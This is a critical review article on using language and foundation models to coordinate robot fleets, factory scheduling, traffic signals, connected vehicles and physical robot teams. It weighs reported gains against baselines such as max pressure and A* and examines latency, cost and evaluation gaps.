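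A* is a reasonable but undemanding baseline. It finds a short path for a single robot, but this task requires a path that a whole chain of robots can follow. Garg and colleagues did not adapt any existing methods for resolving deadlocks, arguing that those methods do not keep robots within radio range. In the large mazes, a simple distance rule chose the leader, so the foundation model only picked the points on the route. *LLMDR* (2025) similarly uses a language model to detect and resolve deadlocks that arise with neural-network path planners.

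### Having models write the planner

The KNAPP study avoids the speed problem by using coding agents to write a planner beforehand. In the same paper, Eder and colleagues developed a planner for the League of Robot Runners, on a grid with 100 to 800 robots. They compared it with two top entries from the 2024 competition, which are strong baselines because their developers tuned them to win. The planner beat the better entry by 7 to 11% at the four lower densities and by 35% with 800 robots, where it completed an average of 4,253 tasks, compared with 3,151 for the competitor. The search took 42 hours and cost about $700 in model use.

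Tang, Zhang and colleagues gave coding agents an existing planner and asked them to adapt it to a single simulated floor modelled on a real warehouse, where 100 robots served narrow aisles and each carried up to two cases. The team ran six searches using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each search had 100 official evaluations on order sequences that the agents could not see. Throughput rose by 22 to 60%, and the gains held on 20 new order sequences.

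Several of the agents found the same bottleneck. More than two thirds of the floor's free squares lie in corridors one robot wide, where a robot that stops to load blocks everything behind it. One agent added a rule that makes robots entering a corridor back off for robots leaving it. This took 45 lines of code and raised throughput from 1.24 to 1.38 tasks per time step.

However, a faulty stopping test made the baseline planner accept the first solution it found and leave more than 99% of its permitted computing time unused. Part of the gain came from using that time, and some of the new versions needed about a hundred times as much computation. An engineer might have achieved some of the gain by fixing the stopping test. But the best version used far less computation than several worse ones, so better rules clearly contributed.

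The improved planners also did well on another layout and with 150 robots. But when outgoing orders made up 80% of the tasks instead of half, the gains shrank to between 3 and 10% for the versions written by Anthropic's models, and the versions by OpenAI's models did 6% worse than the original. A code review also found that one version started a new one-second time limit after using most of the old one, a problem that did not show up in the throughput score. Tang, Zhang and colleagues found that the typical improvement changed only 27 lines, which an expert can check, but Eder and colleagues describe their finished programs as tightly entangled and difficult to audit.

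### Bidding for jobs in a factory

The best-known factory simulation is in *A Large Language Model-based multi-agent manufacturing system for intelligent shopfloor* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2024). It updates the contract net protocol by using a language model to evaluate the bids. For example, when a workpiece comes off a lathe and needs milling, the lathe's server agent, a program connected to the machine, alerts the bid inviter agent. The bid inviter then requests bids from every machine that can do the milling. Each machine's bidder agent looks up the machine's status and returns a bid.

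The inviting and bidding agents are ordinary programs. The bid inviter combines the bids and the overall goal into a natural-language question. The thinking agent, which runs on Alibaba's Qwen model, reasons through the options and recommends a machine. The decision agent, also a language model, extracts the choice in a form the other programs can process, and the workpiece moves on. In effect, a single model assigns all the workpieces, one at a time, so this is closer to central planning than to a negotiation between models.

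Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 15 standard scheduling problems with 4 to 15 machines and 10 to 30 jobs. They compared it with three rules for choosing a machine: pick one at random, pick the one that does the job fastest, or pick the one with the least work waiting. They combined each method with three ways of picking the next workpiece from a machine's queue, which gives 45 comparisons. The language model had the shortest makespan in 39 of them, the least-waiting-work rule did best in five, and the fastest-machine rule did best in one. With first-come-first-served queues, the model's makespans were on average about 13% shorter than those of the best rule for each problem. The model also had the shortest makespans in a laboratory with real machines.

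These rules are weak baselines because each ignores half of the available information. Suppose mill A needs 4 minutes for a job but has 10 minutes of work waiting. Mill B needs 7 minutes and has 2 minutes waiting, and mill C needs 12 minutes and is free. The fastest-machine rule picks mill A, which finishes after 14 minutes, and the waiting-work rule picks mill C, which finishes after 12. A simple rule that adds the two times picks mill B, which finishes after 9. A language model given both times can make the same choice, but Zhao and colleagues did not compare theirs with this rule or a scheduling solver, so their results do not show how close the model came to the best schedule. They also report one result per case and no decision times, although each assignment requires two consecutive model calls.

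Lim, Vogel-Heuser and Kovalenko (2024), in *Large Language Model-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, gave the product its own agent, based on GPT-4. The agent sent requests to three simulated machines to mill, drill and thread a part, and selected the section of machine code for each. It succeeded in all 50 trials of two-step jobs and in 43 of 50 trials of four-step jobs. Three of the seven failures came from wrong commands, three from steps that never ran, and one from the wrong section of machine code.

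An 86% success rate over four steps corresponds to about 96% per step, and at that rate a ten-step job would succeed about 69% of the time. Lim and colleagues observed that errors increased as instructions got longer. The instructions already gave the order of the steps, the factory had only one product in it, and the test had no baseline. The test shows how well GPT-4 passed on work orders in 2024, but the machines had nothing to compete for, so there was little to coordinate.

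Several newer scheduling papers try to avoid calling a language model for every decision. *EvoDR* (2026) and *DSevolve* (2026) use a language model to develop dispatching rules for changing conditions, an approach similar to that of the warehouse coding agents. *Harmonizing Real-Time Constraints and Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proposes an asynchronous design, so that slow reasoning need not delay urgent decisions. *DScheLLM* (2026) keeps the model as the scheduler but fine-tunes it for that role. *Toward Self-Organizing Production Logistics* (Klein, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists how individual language-model agents respond to disturbances as an open research question, with a laboratory study planned.

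### How demanding the comparisons were

| Study | Largest simulated group | Runs per setting | Strongest baseline | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Arkin and colleagues | 32 robots | 10 | Other arrangements of language models | Calls and tokens |
| Chen, Koenig and Dilkina | 16 robots | 5 | None | 15 to 30 seconds per step |
| Garg and colleagues | 50 robots | 11 or 20 | A* search | Time and tokens per call |
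| Zhao and colleagues | 15 machines | One result per case | Two simple dispatching rules | Not reported |
| Lim and colleagues | 3 machines | 50 | None | Not reported |
| Eder and colleagues, competition | 800 robots | 8 | Top competition entry | $700 for the search |
| Tang, Zhang and colleagues | 150 robots | 20 | General planner with a flaw | Computing time |

The two studies that run no foundation model during operation have the largest groups and the strongest baseline. None of the other five compares its model with a leading fleet planner or a scheduling solver. Their groups are also small. By comparison, the planner by Li, Tinka and colleagues routed 1,000 simulated robots in 2020.

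Even the studies that report delays leave them out of their results. In the grid simulations by both Chen teams, the robots wait until the model has finished, and only their moves count toward the measured time. If 32 robots on a real floor stood still for 20 seconds before each move, they would lose more than ten robot-minutes each time. A team could avoid this by planning ahead while the robots drive, but the plan would then depend on a forecast of their positions.

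### Models with solvers, and models alone

In hybrid systems, a language model interprets the input and a solver optimises the plan. In *Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (2025), the model reads a plain-language report from a building site and translates it into changes to an optimisation problem. If a foreman writes that two of the bricklaying robots are out of service, the model selects the constraint "number of robots" and enters the robot type and a reduction of two. The solver then recalculates the assignments. The model can only fill in constraint types that an engineer has defined, which makes its errors easier to spot.

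*FLEET* (2025) gives the model more influence. The model takes an instruction, identifies the dependencies between tasks, and rates how well each robot suits each task. A solver then finds the schedule with the shortest makespan. When time is too short for the solver, the system switches to a faster auction.

The clearest evidence for hybrids comes from *PIP-LLM* (2025), which combines a language model with a symbolic planner and a solver. In a simulated warehouse with up to 12 robots, the researchers ran ten tasks ten times each, some with misspelled instructions. Three language-model planners without this combination succeeded only in the first task.

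That comparison shows what the solver adds to the language model, but not whether the model is better than having a dispatcher enter the same tasks into the solver through a form. The model is worth using if the form would take too long, if the instructions are too varied for any form, or if the people who give them cannot use one. None of these studies measures whether any of these conditions holds.

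Path finding is also hard to divide between a planner and a model. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina point out that a planner which resolves all the conflicts between robots has already solved the problem, so the model contributes nothing. Leaving the conflicts to the model, however, means relying on it for the part it does badly. One solution, from Garg and colleagues, is to give the model a separate decision that comes up only rarely.

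The main argument for using foundation models alone is flexibility. Zhao and colleagues stress that their system needs no mathematical model of the factory and no training, and that a manager can change its goal by rewriting a few sentences. A foundation model can also take account of a fact that no engineer foresaw, such as a note that a machine has been making odd noises. Another argument is that the models are improving. In the warehouse task by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, the feedback arrangement succeeded in 10% of trials with GPT-3.5 and 62.5% with GPT-4, and today's models are far stronger than either.

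But a stronger model also makes fewer mistakes when it prepares a problem for a solver, and it writes better planning code. There is little reason to have a model work out assignments and routes that a solver can handle in milliseconds. The argument for using models alone is strongest when the hard part is deciding what the problem is. The simulations hardly test this, because the researchers supply the tasks, the permitted moves and the goal.

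## Simulation studies of traffic signals and cooperating vehicles

Language models that control traffic signals face a tougher comparison than those that schedule factories, because most studies test them against a simple and very effective control rule. At each step, a signal controller picks a phase, which is a set of movements that can have a green light together without crossing paths. The standard simulated junction has four phases: straight-on traffic from the east and west, left turns from the east and west, and the same two for the north and south. Right turns are always allowed.

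### The max pressure rule

Under the max pressure rule, a signal controller counts the cars waiting to make each movement and subtracts the cars already queuing on the road that movement leads to. It adds up the results for the movements in each phase to get the phase's pressure, then gives the green light to the phase with the highest pressure. The subtraction keeps a junction from sending cars into a road that has no room for them.

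*LLMLight* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a moment at a simulated junction in Hangzhou, China, when 14 cars were waiting. The table uses the paper's total for each signal phase, but the split between the approaches and the queues on the exit roads are invented. The exit queues are three cars each to the east and west, and none to the north or south.

| Phase | Cars waiting | Cars queuing on the exit roads | Pressure |
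|---|---|---|---|
| East and west, straight on | 3 + 2 | 3 + 3 | −1 |
| East and west, left turns | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| North and south, straight on | 1 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 2 |
| North and south, left turns | 4 + 3 | 3 + 3 | 1 |

The rule gives the green light to north and south traffic going straight on, although only two cars are waiting there, because the seven cars turning left would only join the queues to the east and west. If those roads were clear, the pressures would be 5, 0, 2 and 7, and the left turns would get the green light. The calculation needs no training and almost no computing power.

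### A language model at one junction

In LLMLight, a program writes a prompt giving the number of queuing and approaching cars in each incoming lane. The prompt also describes the junction and the four possible signal phases, and advises the model to favour long queues and pay less attention to distant cars. The model writes out its reasoning and chooses a phase. At the Hangzhou junction, it compared the four queues and chose the left turns from north and south, because seven cars were waiting there. It had no information about the exit roads, so it would have made the same choice if they had been full.

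The advice nearly specifies the answer. A short program that always picks the longest queue would have chosen the same phase, but Lai and colleagues did not include such a program among their baselines. Even so, some models could not apply the advice. Llama 2 prioritised cars that were still approaching, and GPT-3.5 recommended releasing the emptiest lanes. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had not been trained for the task, the average trip in Hangzhou took 1,136 seconds, compared with 621 when the signals changed at random.

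Lai and colleagues solved this problem by training smaller models for about $153. They recorded GPT-4's written decisions in the simulator and trained the models on those that a separate neural network rated best. After training, the same Llama 3 model cut the average trip to 312 seconds.

The tests ran in CityFlow, an open-source traffic simulator, on street layouts from districts in Jinan (12 junctions), Hangzhou (16) and New York (196). Most runs covered one hour, with green phases of 30 seconds. The baselines were fixed timing, max pressure and several reinforcement-learning controllers, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error in a simulator.

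On the five Jinan and Hangzhou datasets, max pressure cut average travel time by 29 to 47% compared with fixed timing, and the best version of LLMLight cut it by another 2 to 5%. On the first Hangzhou dataset, LLMLight reduced average travel time from max pressure's 325 seconds to 311, and the average wait from 50 seconds to 39. The strongest reinforcement-learning controller, Advanced-CoLight, had a slightly lower travel time there, 304 seconds, but it also received data from neighbouring junctions.

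LLMLight had a clearer advantage in cities where the controllers had not been trained. When Lai and colleagues trained controllers in one city and tested them in the other, the reinforcement-learning controllers got noticeably worse, but LLMLight did not. On the New York network, with controllers trained in Jinan, cars waited 50 to 58% longer under the best reinforcement-learning controllers than under LLMLight.

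### Junctions that share information

*CoLLMLight* (Yuan, Lai and Liu, 2025) also gives each junction's model information about neighbouring lanes, but only those more than half full, to keep the text short. The model can then hold back cars that would run into a jam, or clear a lane before a wave of traffic arrives.

One published decision shows why a plausible explanation is weak evidence of a good choice. Six cars were queuing to turn left from the west, and two to go straight on from the east. The road feeding the eastern approach had 19 queuing cars and was 91% full. The model gave the green light to the two cars from the east to relieve the road behind them. But in its own forecast, 19 cars would be queuing on that road whichever phase it chose, and the eastern lane already had room for more cars because it was only 6% full. The forecast also showed that the left-turn phase would release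 eight cars instead of two.

The final version, *CoLLMLight* (Yuan, Lai and Liu, 2026), divides the work into a slow part and a fast part. In the background, the model analyses recent traffic at the junction and neighbouring junctions and stores its advice as text. When the signal is due to change, a shorter call to the model combines the stored advice with the latest traffic counts. The researchers trained the model on an invented grid of 16 junctions and tested it on street networks it had not seen.

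On the two New York datasets, average travel time was 18% and 14% shorter than with max pressure. In the first, travel time fell from 1,223 to 1,000 seconds and the average wait from 153 to 91 seconds. In Jinan and Hangzhou, travel time was only 2% and 5% shorter. Removing the background reasoning raised travel time in the first New York dataset to 1,155 seconds but changed it by less than a second in Jinan and Hangzhou, where the junctions are further apart. The evidence that language models can coordinate signals therefore comes mostly from one dense network, whose traffic the dataset's creators reconstructed from taxi trips.

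In other systems, junctions send each other written messages. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the junctions into two groups, arranged like the black and white squares of a chessboard. One group decides first and writes to its neighbours, for example about an approaching ambulance, and the other group reads the messages before deciding. *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models* (2026) tests a similar idea on 16 simulated junctions with three road incidents at once. Each junction passes on the warnings it receives, and junctions on the affected route shorten the green light for traffic heading towards the incident.

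### Different studies, different rankings

Traffic-R1 uses a small model with 3 billion parameters, trained first on 3,000 traffic situations with answers approved by human experts and then by trial and error in a simulator. *ProcessLight* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of the same size to reason in fixed steps and make checkable claims, such as that one queue is longer than another. A program compares each claim with the simulator's counts and penalises false ones, so the model gets less credit for a right answer with faulty reasoning.

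Four studies used the same Hangzhou traffic, with 2,983 vehicles in an hour. The table gives average travel times in seconds, and the second row from the top is the benchmark for the others.

| Controller | Lai and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Zou and colleagues | Zhao, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 616 | 616 | 498 | 565 |
| Max pressure | 325 | 325 | 290 | 344 |
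| Advanced-CoLight | 304 | 428 | 485 | 329 |
| LLMLight | 311 | 312 | 299 | 337 |
| CoLLMLight | – | 309 | 298 | 336 |
| Traffic-R1 | – | – | 278 | 335 |
| ProcessLight | – | – | – | 315 |
| Green phase | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |

In each of the last three columns, the study's own system comes first. But max pressure, which needs no training, took 290 seconds in one study and 344 in another, even though both used the same simulator, traffic data and green time. This 19% gap is larger than any language model's lead over max pressure in the table. LLMLight and CoLLMLight both beat max pressure in Yuan's and Zhao's studies but lost to it in Zou's.

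The results for Advanced-CoLight vary even more. The last three studies trained it on an invented grid and tested it in Hangzhou without further training. It was 68% slower than max pressure in Zou and colleagues' tests and 32% slower in Yuan and colleagues' tests. In Zhao, Zhou and colleagues' tests, it was 4% faster than max pressure and also beat all three earlier language-model systems. Some of the apparent advantage of language models in unfamiliar cities may therefore come from poorly trained competitors.

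Larger percentages need the same caution. *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports travel times 20% shorter than those of its baselines across the Jinan, Hangzhou and New York networks. Its system forecasts queues and uses a second language model to correct the first one's decisions. *OracleTSC* reports a 75% reduction in travel time with a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters. The importance of that figure depends on the baseline. It would be a remarkable gain over max pressure, but an ordinary one over an untrained model, since Lai and colleagues cut travel time by 73% by training such a model.

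### Ambulances and accidents

Max pressure does not distinguish ambulances from other cars and cannot use written accident reports. Zou and colleagues collected 200 written examples of incidents from traffic authorities, such as people running onto the road, and counted the traffic managers' responses as correct. Traffic-R1 chose the correct response in 85% of cases, compared with 42% for LLMLight and 25% for random guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model, reached 93% without traffic training.

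In a simulation where 5% of vehicles were emergency vehicles, those vehicles took an average of 216 seconds to complete their trips with Traffic-R1 and 288 seconds with max pressure. In *ReasonLight* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reinforcement-learning controller proposes each signal phase and a foundation model reviews it using camera images. This cut emergency vehicles' waiting time by up to 88.7% compared with the controller alone.

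Neither comparison includes a fixed rule that gives an approaching ambulance a green light, although many cities already use such rules, with a transmitter in the vehicle. The case for a foundation model is stronger for events for which nobody has written a rule. Even then, the model need not have full control. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) calls direct real-time control by a language model problematic. It proposes that the model interpret forecasts and recommend adjustments, while another controller generates the signal changes and a safety filter checks them.

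### A live trial at ten junctions

Traffic-R1 has also controlled real traffic signals, in what appears to be the only published live trial of a foundation model in this role. It ran ten junctions used by more than 55,000 drivers a day in an unnamed Chinese city. Over six weeks, researchers compared it with manual control by traffic staff.

| Measure | Manual control | Traffic-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
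| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | −9.3% |
| Longest queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | −4.4% |
| Staff working hours | More than 2 | More than 0.5 | About −75% |

The abstract gives more cautious figures, with queues more than 5% shorter and the workload halved. Several of the researchers work for the company PCITECH, so the evaluation was not independent. The results table does not include travel times, crashes or the day-to-day variation in queues. Zou and colleagues write that restrictions by traffic authorities kept them from studying the model's errors at large scale or collecting drivers' reactions.

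In the researchers' own Hangzhou simulation, max pressure was 42% faster than fixed timing, and Traffic-R1 was only 4% faster than max pressure, so a live test against max pressure might have found a much smaller gain than the trial did, or none. The trial is good evidence that a small language model can run real signals for weeks and save staff time, but weaker evidence of coordination between junctions, because messages between them made little difference to ordinary traffic in the simulations.

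The developers of LLMLight have announced plans to deploy it with a Chinese institute. So far they have reported a review in which four police officers, nine drivers and two AI specialists judged the model's decisions in five simulated situations. All 15 reviewers approved of the decisions, but the review did not include traffic measurements.

### What vehicles send each other

Cars can also cooperate by sharing what they detect or intend to do. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) gives the example of a pedestrian hidden from an approaching car. A language-model agent in another car or a roadside unit can report the pedestrian to the approaching car, but the message must arrive before that car has to brake.

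The sender's three main options are to send sensor features (the numbers into which a neural network has condensed a camera image or laser scan), a list of detected objects with their positions and speeds, or sentences. The sizes below are invented to illustrate the differences.

| Message | Assumed content | Data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor features | 100 × 100 squares with 64 bytes each, ten times a second | 51 megabits per second |
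| Detected objects | 20 objects with 32 bytes each, ten times a second | 51 kilobits per second |
| Sentences | 200 characters, once a second | 1.6 kilobits per second |

If cars share neural-network features, the receiving car can combine faint evidence from the sender with its own, but both cars need compatible networks. An object list is compact, but it leaves out anything the sender failed to detect. Sentences can describe unusual situations and intentions, but they usually give positions less precisely.

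In *V2V-LLM* (Chiu, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025), one language model receives features from several cars and answers questions about where objects are, which ones matter, and what path a car should take. It did better than other ways of combining the cars' data, but only in an open-loop test on recorded drives.

*LangCoop* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has vehicles send each other sentences and tests this in closed loop in the driving simulator CARLA. The messages are under 2 kilobytes, 96% smaller than images, and driving performance remained competitive. But images are an easy baseline to beat on bandwidth. The object list in the table takes only 640 bytes, so any advantage of sentences must come from what they can express.

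### Negotiating at a junction

Suppose car A is about to turn left across the path of oncoming car B. Each car's model outputs the car's intended move. A's model proposes that A wait, B's model agrees that B will keep its speed, and ordinary driving software turns the agreement into a path and a speed for each car. If a third car blocks A's exit, the two models have to negotiate again.

In *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), language models negotiate, and an evaluation of the cars' earlier decisions feeds into the next round, much as in the prompt-check-revise loop for robots. A separate module turns the agreed intention into points for the car to drive through. In ten kinds of difficult encounters in CARLA, the system's success rate was 11% higher than that of existing approaches. We can't tell from the success rate alone whether the failures were collisions or cars that waited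 too long, which are very different problems on a real road.

A fixed right-of-way rule also settles the encounter between A and B without any messages. Negotiation is useful where the rule doesn't settle who goes first or does so inefficiently, for example when four cars reach a junction together or a delivery van blocks a lane.

### Why delay matters more in a car

A signal controller decides once per green phase, every 15 to 30 seconds in these simulations. Lai and colleagues measured 8.6 seconds per decision for GPT-4 and 2.5 seconds for their trained Llama 3 model. The fast part of CoLLMLight takes about 1 second, which is shorter than a yellow light. Even GPT-4 could decide in time if it started before the green phase ended, although its traffic counts would be several seconds old.

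A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in 1 second and about 120 metres in 8.6 seconds. Its steering and braking need updates many times a second, so a language model that takes this long to respond can only handle slower decisions, such as which car goes first. Yuan and colleagues note that discussion between models adds to the delay. CoLMDriver therefore runs negotiation and driving control in parallel.

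Mistakes also have different consequences for signals and cars. The movements within a signal phase never conflict, so a model that picks the wrong phase delays traffic but does not send cars into each other. A model driving a car has no equivalent set of options that are always safe. Even stopping, which is usually safe, is unsafe on a railway crossing or in front of a lorry.

Language models are also cheaper to run for signals. Lai and colleagues estimate that one machine with four graphics processors could run their Llama 3 model for 100 junctions at about $22,000 a year. That is modest for a city, but the max pressure control rule doesn't need such a machine.

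### What the simulators leave out

Yuan and colleagues tested what happens when wireless messages get lost. When they cut off a randomly chosen neighbour with a probability of 50%, travel time in New York rose by less than 3%. Advice that arrived one step late had a similarly small effect. This is reassuring for signals, which can always fall back on their own counts, but a car that misses the warning about the hidden pedestrian may have no other source of information.

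CityFlow gives each controller exact vehicle counts, while a real junction relies on cameras and on wire loops under the road. If the loop in a left-turn lane fails and reports no cars, max pressure has no basis for giving that lane a green light, and neither does a language model that relies on the count. A model that also receives the lane's history might detect the error, but the robustness tests by Yuan and colleagues covered only late and missing information, not false counts.

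The simulated junctions are simpler than real ones. They have four signal phases, none of them for pedestrians. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) criticises the simplified signal timing in earlier research and uses the eight-phase arrangement of real controllers. At one simulated junction, its controller cut average delay by 11 to 32%, depending on the movement, compared with optimised signals that respond to detectors. It did worse when traffic patterns differed substantially from those in training.

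Lai and colleagues warn that drivers used to a regular signal sequence may behave differently when the next phase is unpredictable. A driver who expects a green light might start too early, and average travel times would not show this.

Simulations of cooperating cars leave out road users who do not take part, and this is the hardest omission to address. Negotiation between cars A and B works because both send messages and keep to what they agree. A human driver in an older car sends no messages, and a cyclist may ignore the right of way. Each cooperating car then has to predict what these road users will do from their movements alone, as driverless cars already do.

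## Laboratory trials on physical machines

In a laboratory, the model depends on sensors for the positions of parts and vehicles, which a simulator can provide exactly, and a command can fail even when the plan is right. Most of the trials described here were small, and researchers stayed close enough to step in. Henkel and colleagues put three quarters of the industrial systems they reviewed at readiness levels 4 to 6, the usual range for such trials.

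### One order in the Stuttgart production cell

The University of Stuttgart has a small modular factory in its laboratory, with conveyors, a storage station, an inspection station and a mobile transport robot. Yuchen Xia and various co-authors have been connecting language models to it since 2023. *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (Xia, Jazdi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with two main kinds of agent. A manager agent turns a person's request into a plan and assigns its parts. Each station has an operator agent that decides what the station does next.

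A language model cannot read raw sensor signals, so a program translates each signal change into a time-stamped sentence. Each agent receives only the sentences about its own station. Its prompt also lists the station's sensors, the commands the agent may give and the standard procedure for routine work. The model outputs a short reason and one command, and ordinary industrial controllers then switch the motors.

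In one example, the manager assigns the storage station to fetch a white plastic cylinder. The log extracts cover less than a minute. The numbers in the conveyor commands are running times in seconds.

| Event in the log | Next command |
|---|---|
| A carrier arrives at the start of conveyor 1 | `conveyor_1_run('forward', 13)` |
| The carrier passes the sensor | `query_inventory_workpiece_position('white plastic cylinder')` |
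| The cylinder is on shelf A_13 | `robot_arm_pick('A_13')` |
| A workpiece arrives at the start of conveyor 2 | `conveyor_2_run('forward', 13)` |
| The workpiece reaches the holder | `export_verify()` |
| The workpiece may leave the station | `conveyor_2_run('forward', 8)` |

This part of the order involves only one station. *Towards autonomous system* (Xia, Shenoy and colleagues, 2023) has a better example of coordination between stations. A customer has returned a wooden nameplate and wants a logo painted on the back. The manager agent planned seven steps: fetch the nameplate from storage, take it to the painting station, print the logo, take it to inspection, test it, take it back, and store it. A second agent split the first trip into five commands for the transport robot: dock at the storage station, load, undock, dock at the painting station, and unload. A language model therefore decided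 which machines worked on the order and in what sequence.

### What the Stuttgart tests measured

In the 2023 test, the manager agent ran on an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Of the 50 plans it generated, 48 could be executed without error and 44 led to the right product, but only three used the minimum number of steps. Nearly all the working plans would therefore have occupied a machine or the transport robot unnecessarily.

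It is unclear how many orders the machines physically completed. The 2023 paper describes the 50 plans as samples generated with its example manager agent. Xia's dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), describes them as plans for 50 different tasks and reports that the laboratory system successfully executed 88% of them.

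The later tests scored individual decisions. For *Incorporating Large Language Models into Production Systems for Enhanced Task Automation*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 test situations, half of them routine and half not covered by the instructions. Human judges found GPT-4o's commands effective in 88% of cases and a small Llama 3 model's in 53%. Some valid commands are not effective. For example, if a workpiece does not move although the conveyor is running, the model can validly wait another five seconds, but this will not help and it should alert a supervisor instead.

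In the other 2024 test, a person operated the cell by hand while the software recorded the events and commands. This produced 68 routine cases and 32 unexpected ones, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o matched the reference in all the routine cases but in only 41% of the unexpected ones. In one wrong answer Xia describes, conveyor 1 had failed to move forward, and the model ran it backwards for two seconds in case something was stuck. The reference answer was to alert the supervisor. Some technicians might have tried the same thing, so a few of the errors may be defensible.

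These results count against the main argument for language models, which is flexibility. The prompts spell out the routine work as if-then rules, which a conventional controller can follow. Xia concedes that conventional control usually handles simple, repetitive tasks more efficiently and reliably. The language model's advantage would have to come from handling unexpected cases, where GPT-4o was wrong more often than right. Current models are much stronger and would probably score higher.

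Extra training raised GPT-4o's score to 100%, but the team trained and tested it on the same 100 cases. The result shows that the model could memorize this cell's procedures, but not how well it would handle a fault that was not in the training data.

The model responded in 0.1 to 1 second on a local server with two data-centre chips, and in 1 to 10 seconds through a cloud service. The team therefore called it only when the cell could pause or when events during the wait would not change the decision. People monitored the experiments continuously, and the July 2024 version needed human approval for its decisions. Xia, Jazdi and colleagues consider anything below 100% accuracy not fully reliable for direct control and suggest using such a system as an assistant that proposes the next action. The team did not measure throughput, whereas Zhao and colleagues at least compared makespans when they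 ran their bidding system on real laboratory machines.

### Early robot teams

Three projects from 2023 and 2024 gave language models whole teams of robots to direct. Their best-known success rates come from simulators.

In *RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023), each robot arm has its own GPT-4 model, and the models exchange messages about who does what until one proposes a joint plan. A program checks whether the arms can reach their targets without colliding and returns any errors to the models. A conventional motion planner then moves the arms. Across six simulated tabletop tasks, each run 20 times, the success rate ranged from 44% for packing groceries to 95% for sweeping up cubes. A single central model with all the information did better on four of the six tasks.

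The physical experiment paired a single robot arm with a person, who moved blocks from cups to a table so that the arm could put them in a bin. The pair completed 17 of 20 runs when the person corrected the robot's mistakes and 13 of 20 without corrections. This is weak evidence that the corrections helped, because a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 27% of the time if they made no difference. Most of the problems came from the object-detection software, which led the arm to pick up the wrong block or none. The experiment shows a robot negotiating with a person, but it did not measure how often two physical arms succeed when their models talk to each other.

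In *SMART-LLM*, Kannan, Venkatesh and Min (2023) had one language model write a program that divides an instruction among robots with different skills. They tested it on 36 household instructions with up to four simulated robots. With GPT-4, the success rate ranged from 62 to 100% across task types. In the hardest group, where robots had to combine their abilities, it was 71%, compared with 14% when a fixed rule assigned the work. However, average success was 48% in five further runs on tasks from that group.

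Kannan and colleagues then used the same method with real ground robots and drones, which patrolled several areas and photographed objects. The robots could already drive to a place, patrol it and take a picture, so the model only had to combine these skills. The team reports that the model assigned a suitable number of robots to each area, but doesn't give the number of trials or a success rate.

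*COHERENT* assigns one step at a time to a drone, a robot dog or an arm, and each robot's own model reports whether the step worked. For example, to move an apple from a low coffee table to a high dining table, the dog picks it up, the drone carries it across and the arm puts it down. The system completed 97.5% of 40 simulated tasks, compared with 62.5% for the best alternative. Without a record of earlier steps, its success rate on tasks that needed all three kinds of robot fell from 100% to 47%. These results are from simulation, so they do not measure how often physical robots could pass objects to one another.

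### Two humanoids with the same weights

In February 2025, the humanoid robot maker Figure published a video of two of its robots putting away groceries together and handing items to each other. According to the accompanying announcement, *Helix*, both robots ran the same vision-language-action model with a single set of weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Figure also reported that the robots had never encountered these groceries before.

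Shared weights mean that both robots run copies of the same network. Each copy receives its own camera images and instruction, and calculates its own robot's movements. The company has to train and maintain only one model, and either robot can take either role. But the robots do not necessarily share a plan or exchange messages. The same weights could run in two robots at opposite ends of a factory that never meet, and two robots with different weights could coordinate well if they sent each other their intended actions.

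The handover in the video required some coordination, because the item would fall if the first robot let go before the second had a firm grip. Each robot could watch the other through its cameras and time its movements to match. However, a person had already assigned the roles in Figure's example prompts. One robot was to hand a bag of cookies to the robot on its right, and the other was to receive the bag and put it in a drawer. The demonstration involved a model and two physical robots, but the model did at most part of the coordinating.

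A video shows that a task worked at least once, but not its success rate, since viewers cannot tell how many attempts failed first or how often someone had to rearrange the scene. The demonstration was separate from Figure's work at BMW, so it is not evidence about factory production.

### Measured trials in 2026

By autumn 2026, several teams had published success rates for two or three real robots working together. *CoPlanVLM* (2026) uses GPT-4o to plan paths from an overhead picture of the room for two TurtleBots, small wheeled research robots. The researchers ran nine instructions twice each, and 15 of the 18 runs succeeded. In the three failures, the system either missed an obstacle or left part of an area uncovered.

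All three mistakes were visible in the plan before the robots moved, so a person who checked each plan could have prevented them. Planning in advance allows such checks, but they require paying someone to do them. A motion-capture system in the laboratory tracked the robots' positions, which removed a common source of error for the planner.

Timing errors are harder to detect beforehand. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning* (2026), two Franka robot arms handed an object from one to the other, lifted a basket together, or passed a piece of rubbish for the second arm to drop into a bin. With a model trained only to imitate demonstrations, one arm opened its gripper too early in the handover and dropped the object. In the lifting task, one arm had not gripped its handle securely before the lift began. In the rubbish task, the receiving arm failed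 to grip the rubbish firmly.

Reinforcement learning on recorded data raised the success rate by 34 percentage points, and 50 practice attempts on the real robots added another 10. The researchers report that the trained model no longer made these mistakes. This suggests that a modest amount of practice can reduce failed handovers, at least on the tasks practised.

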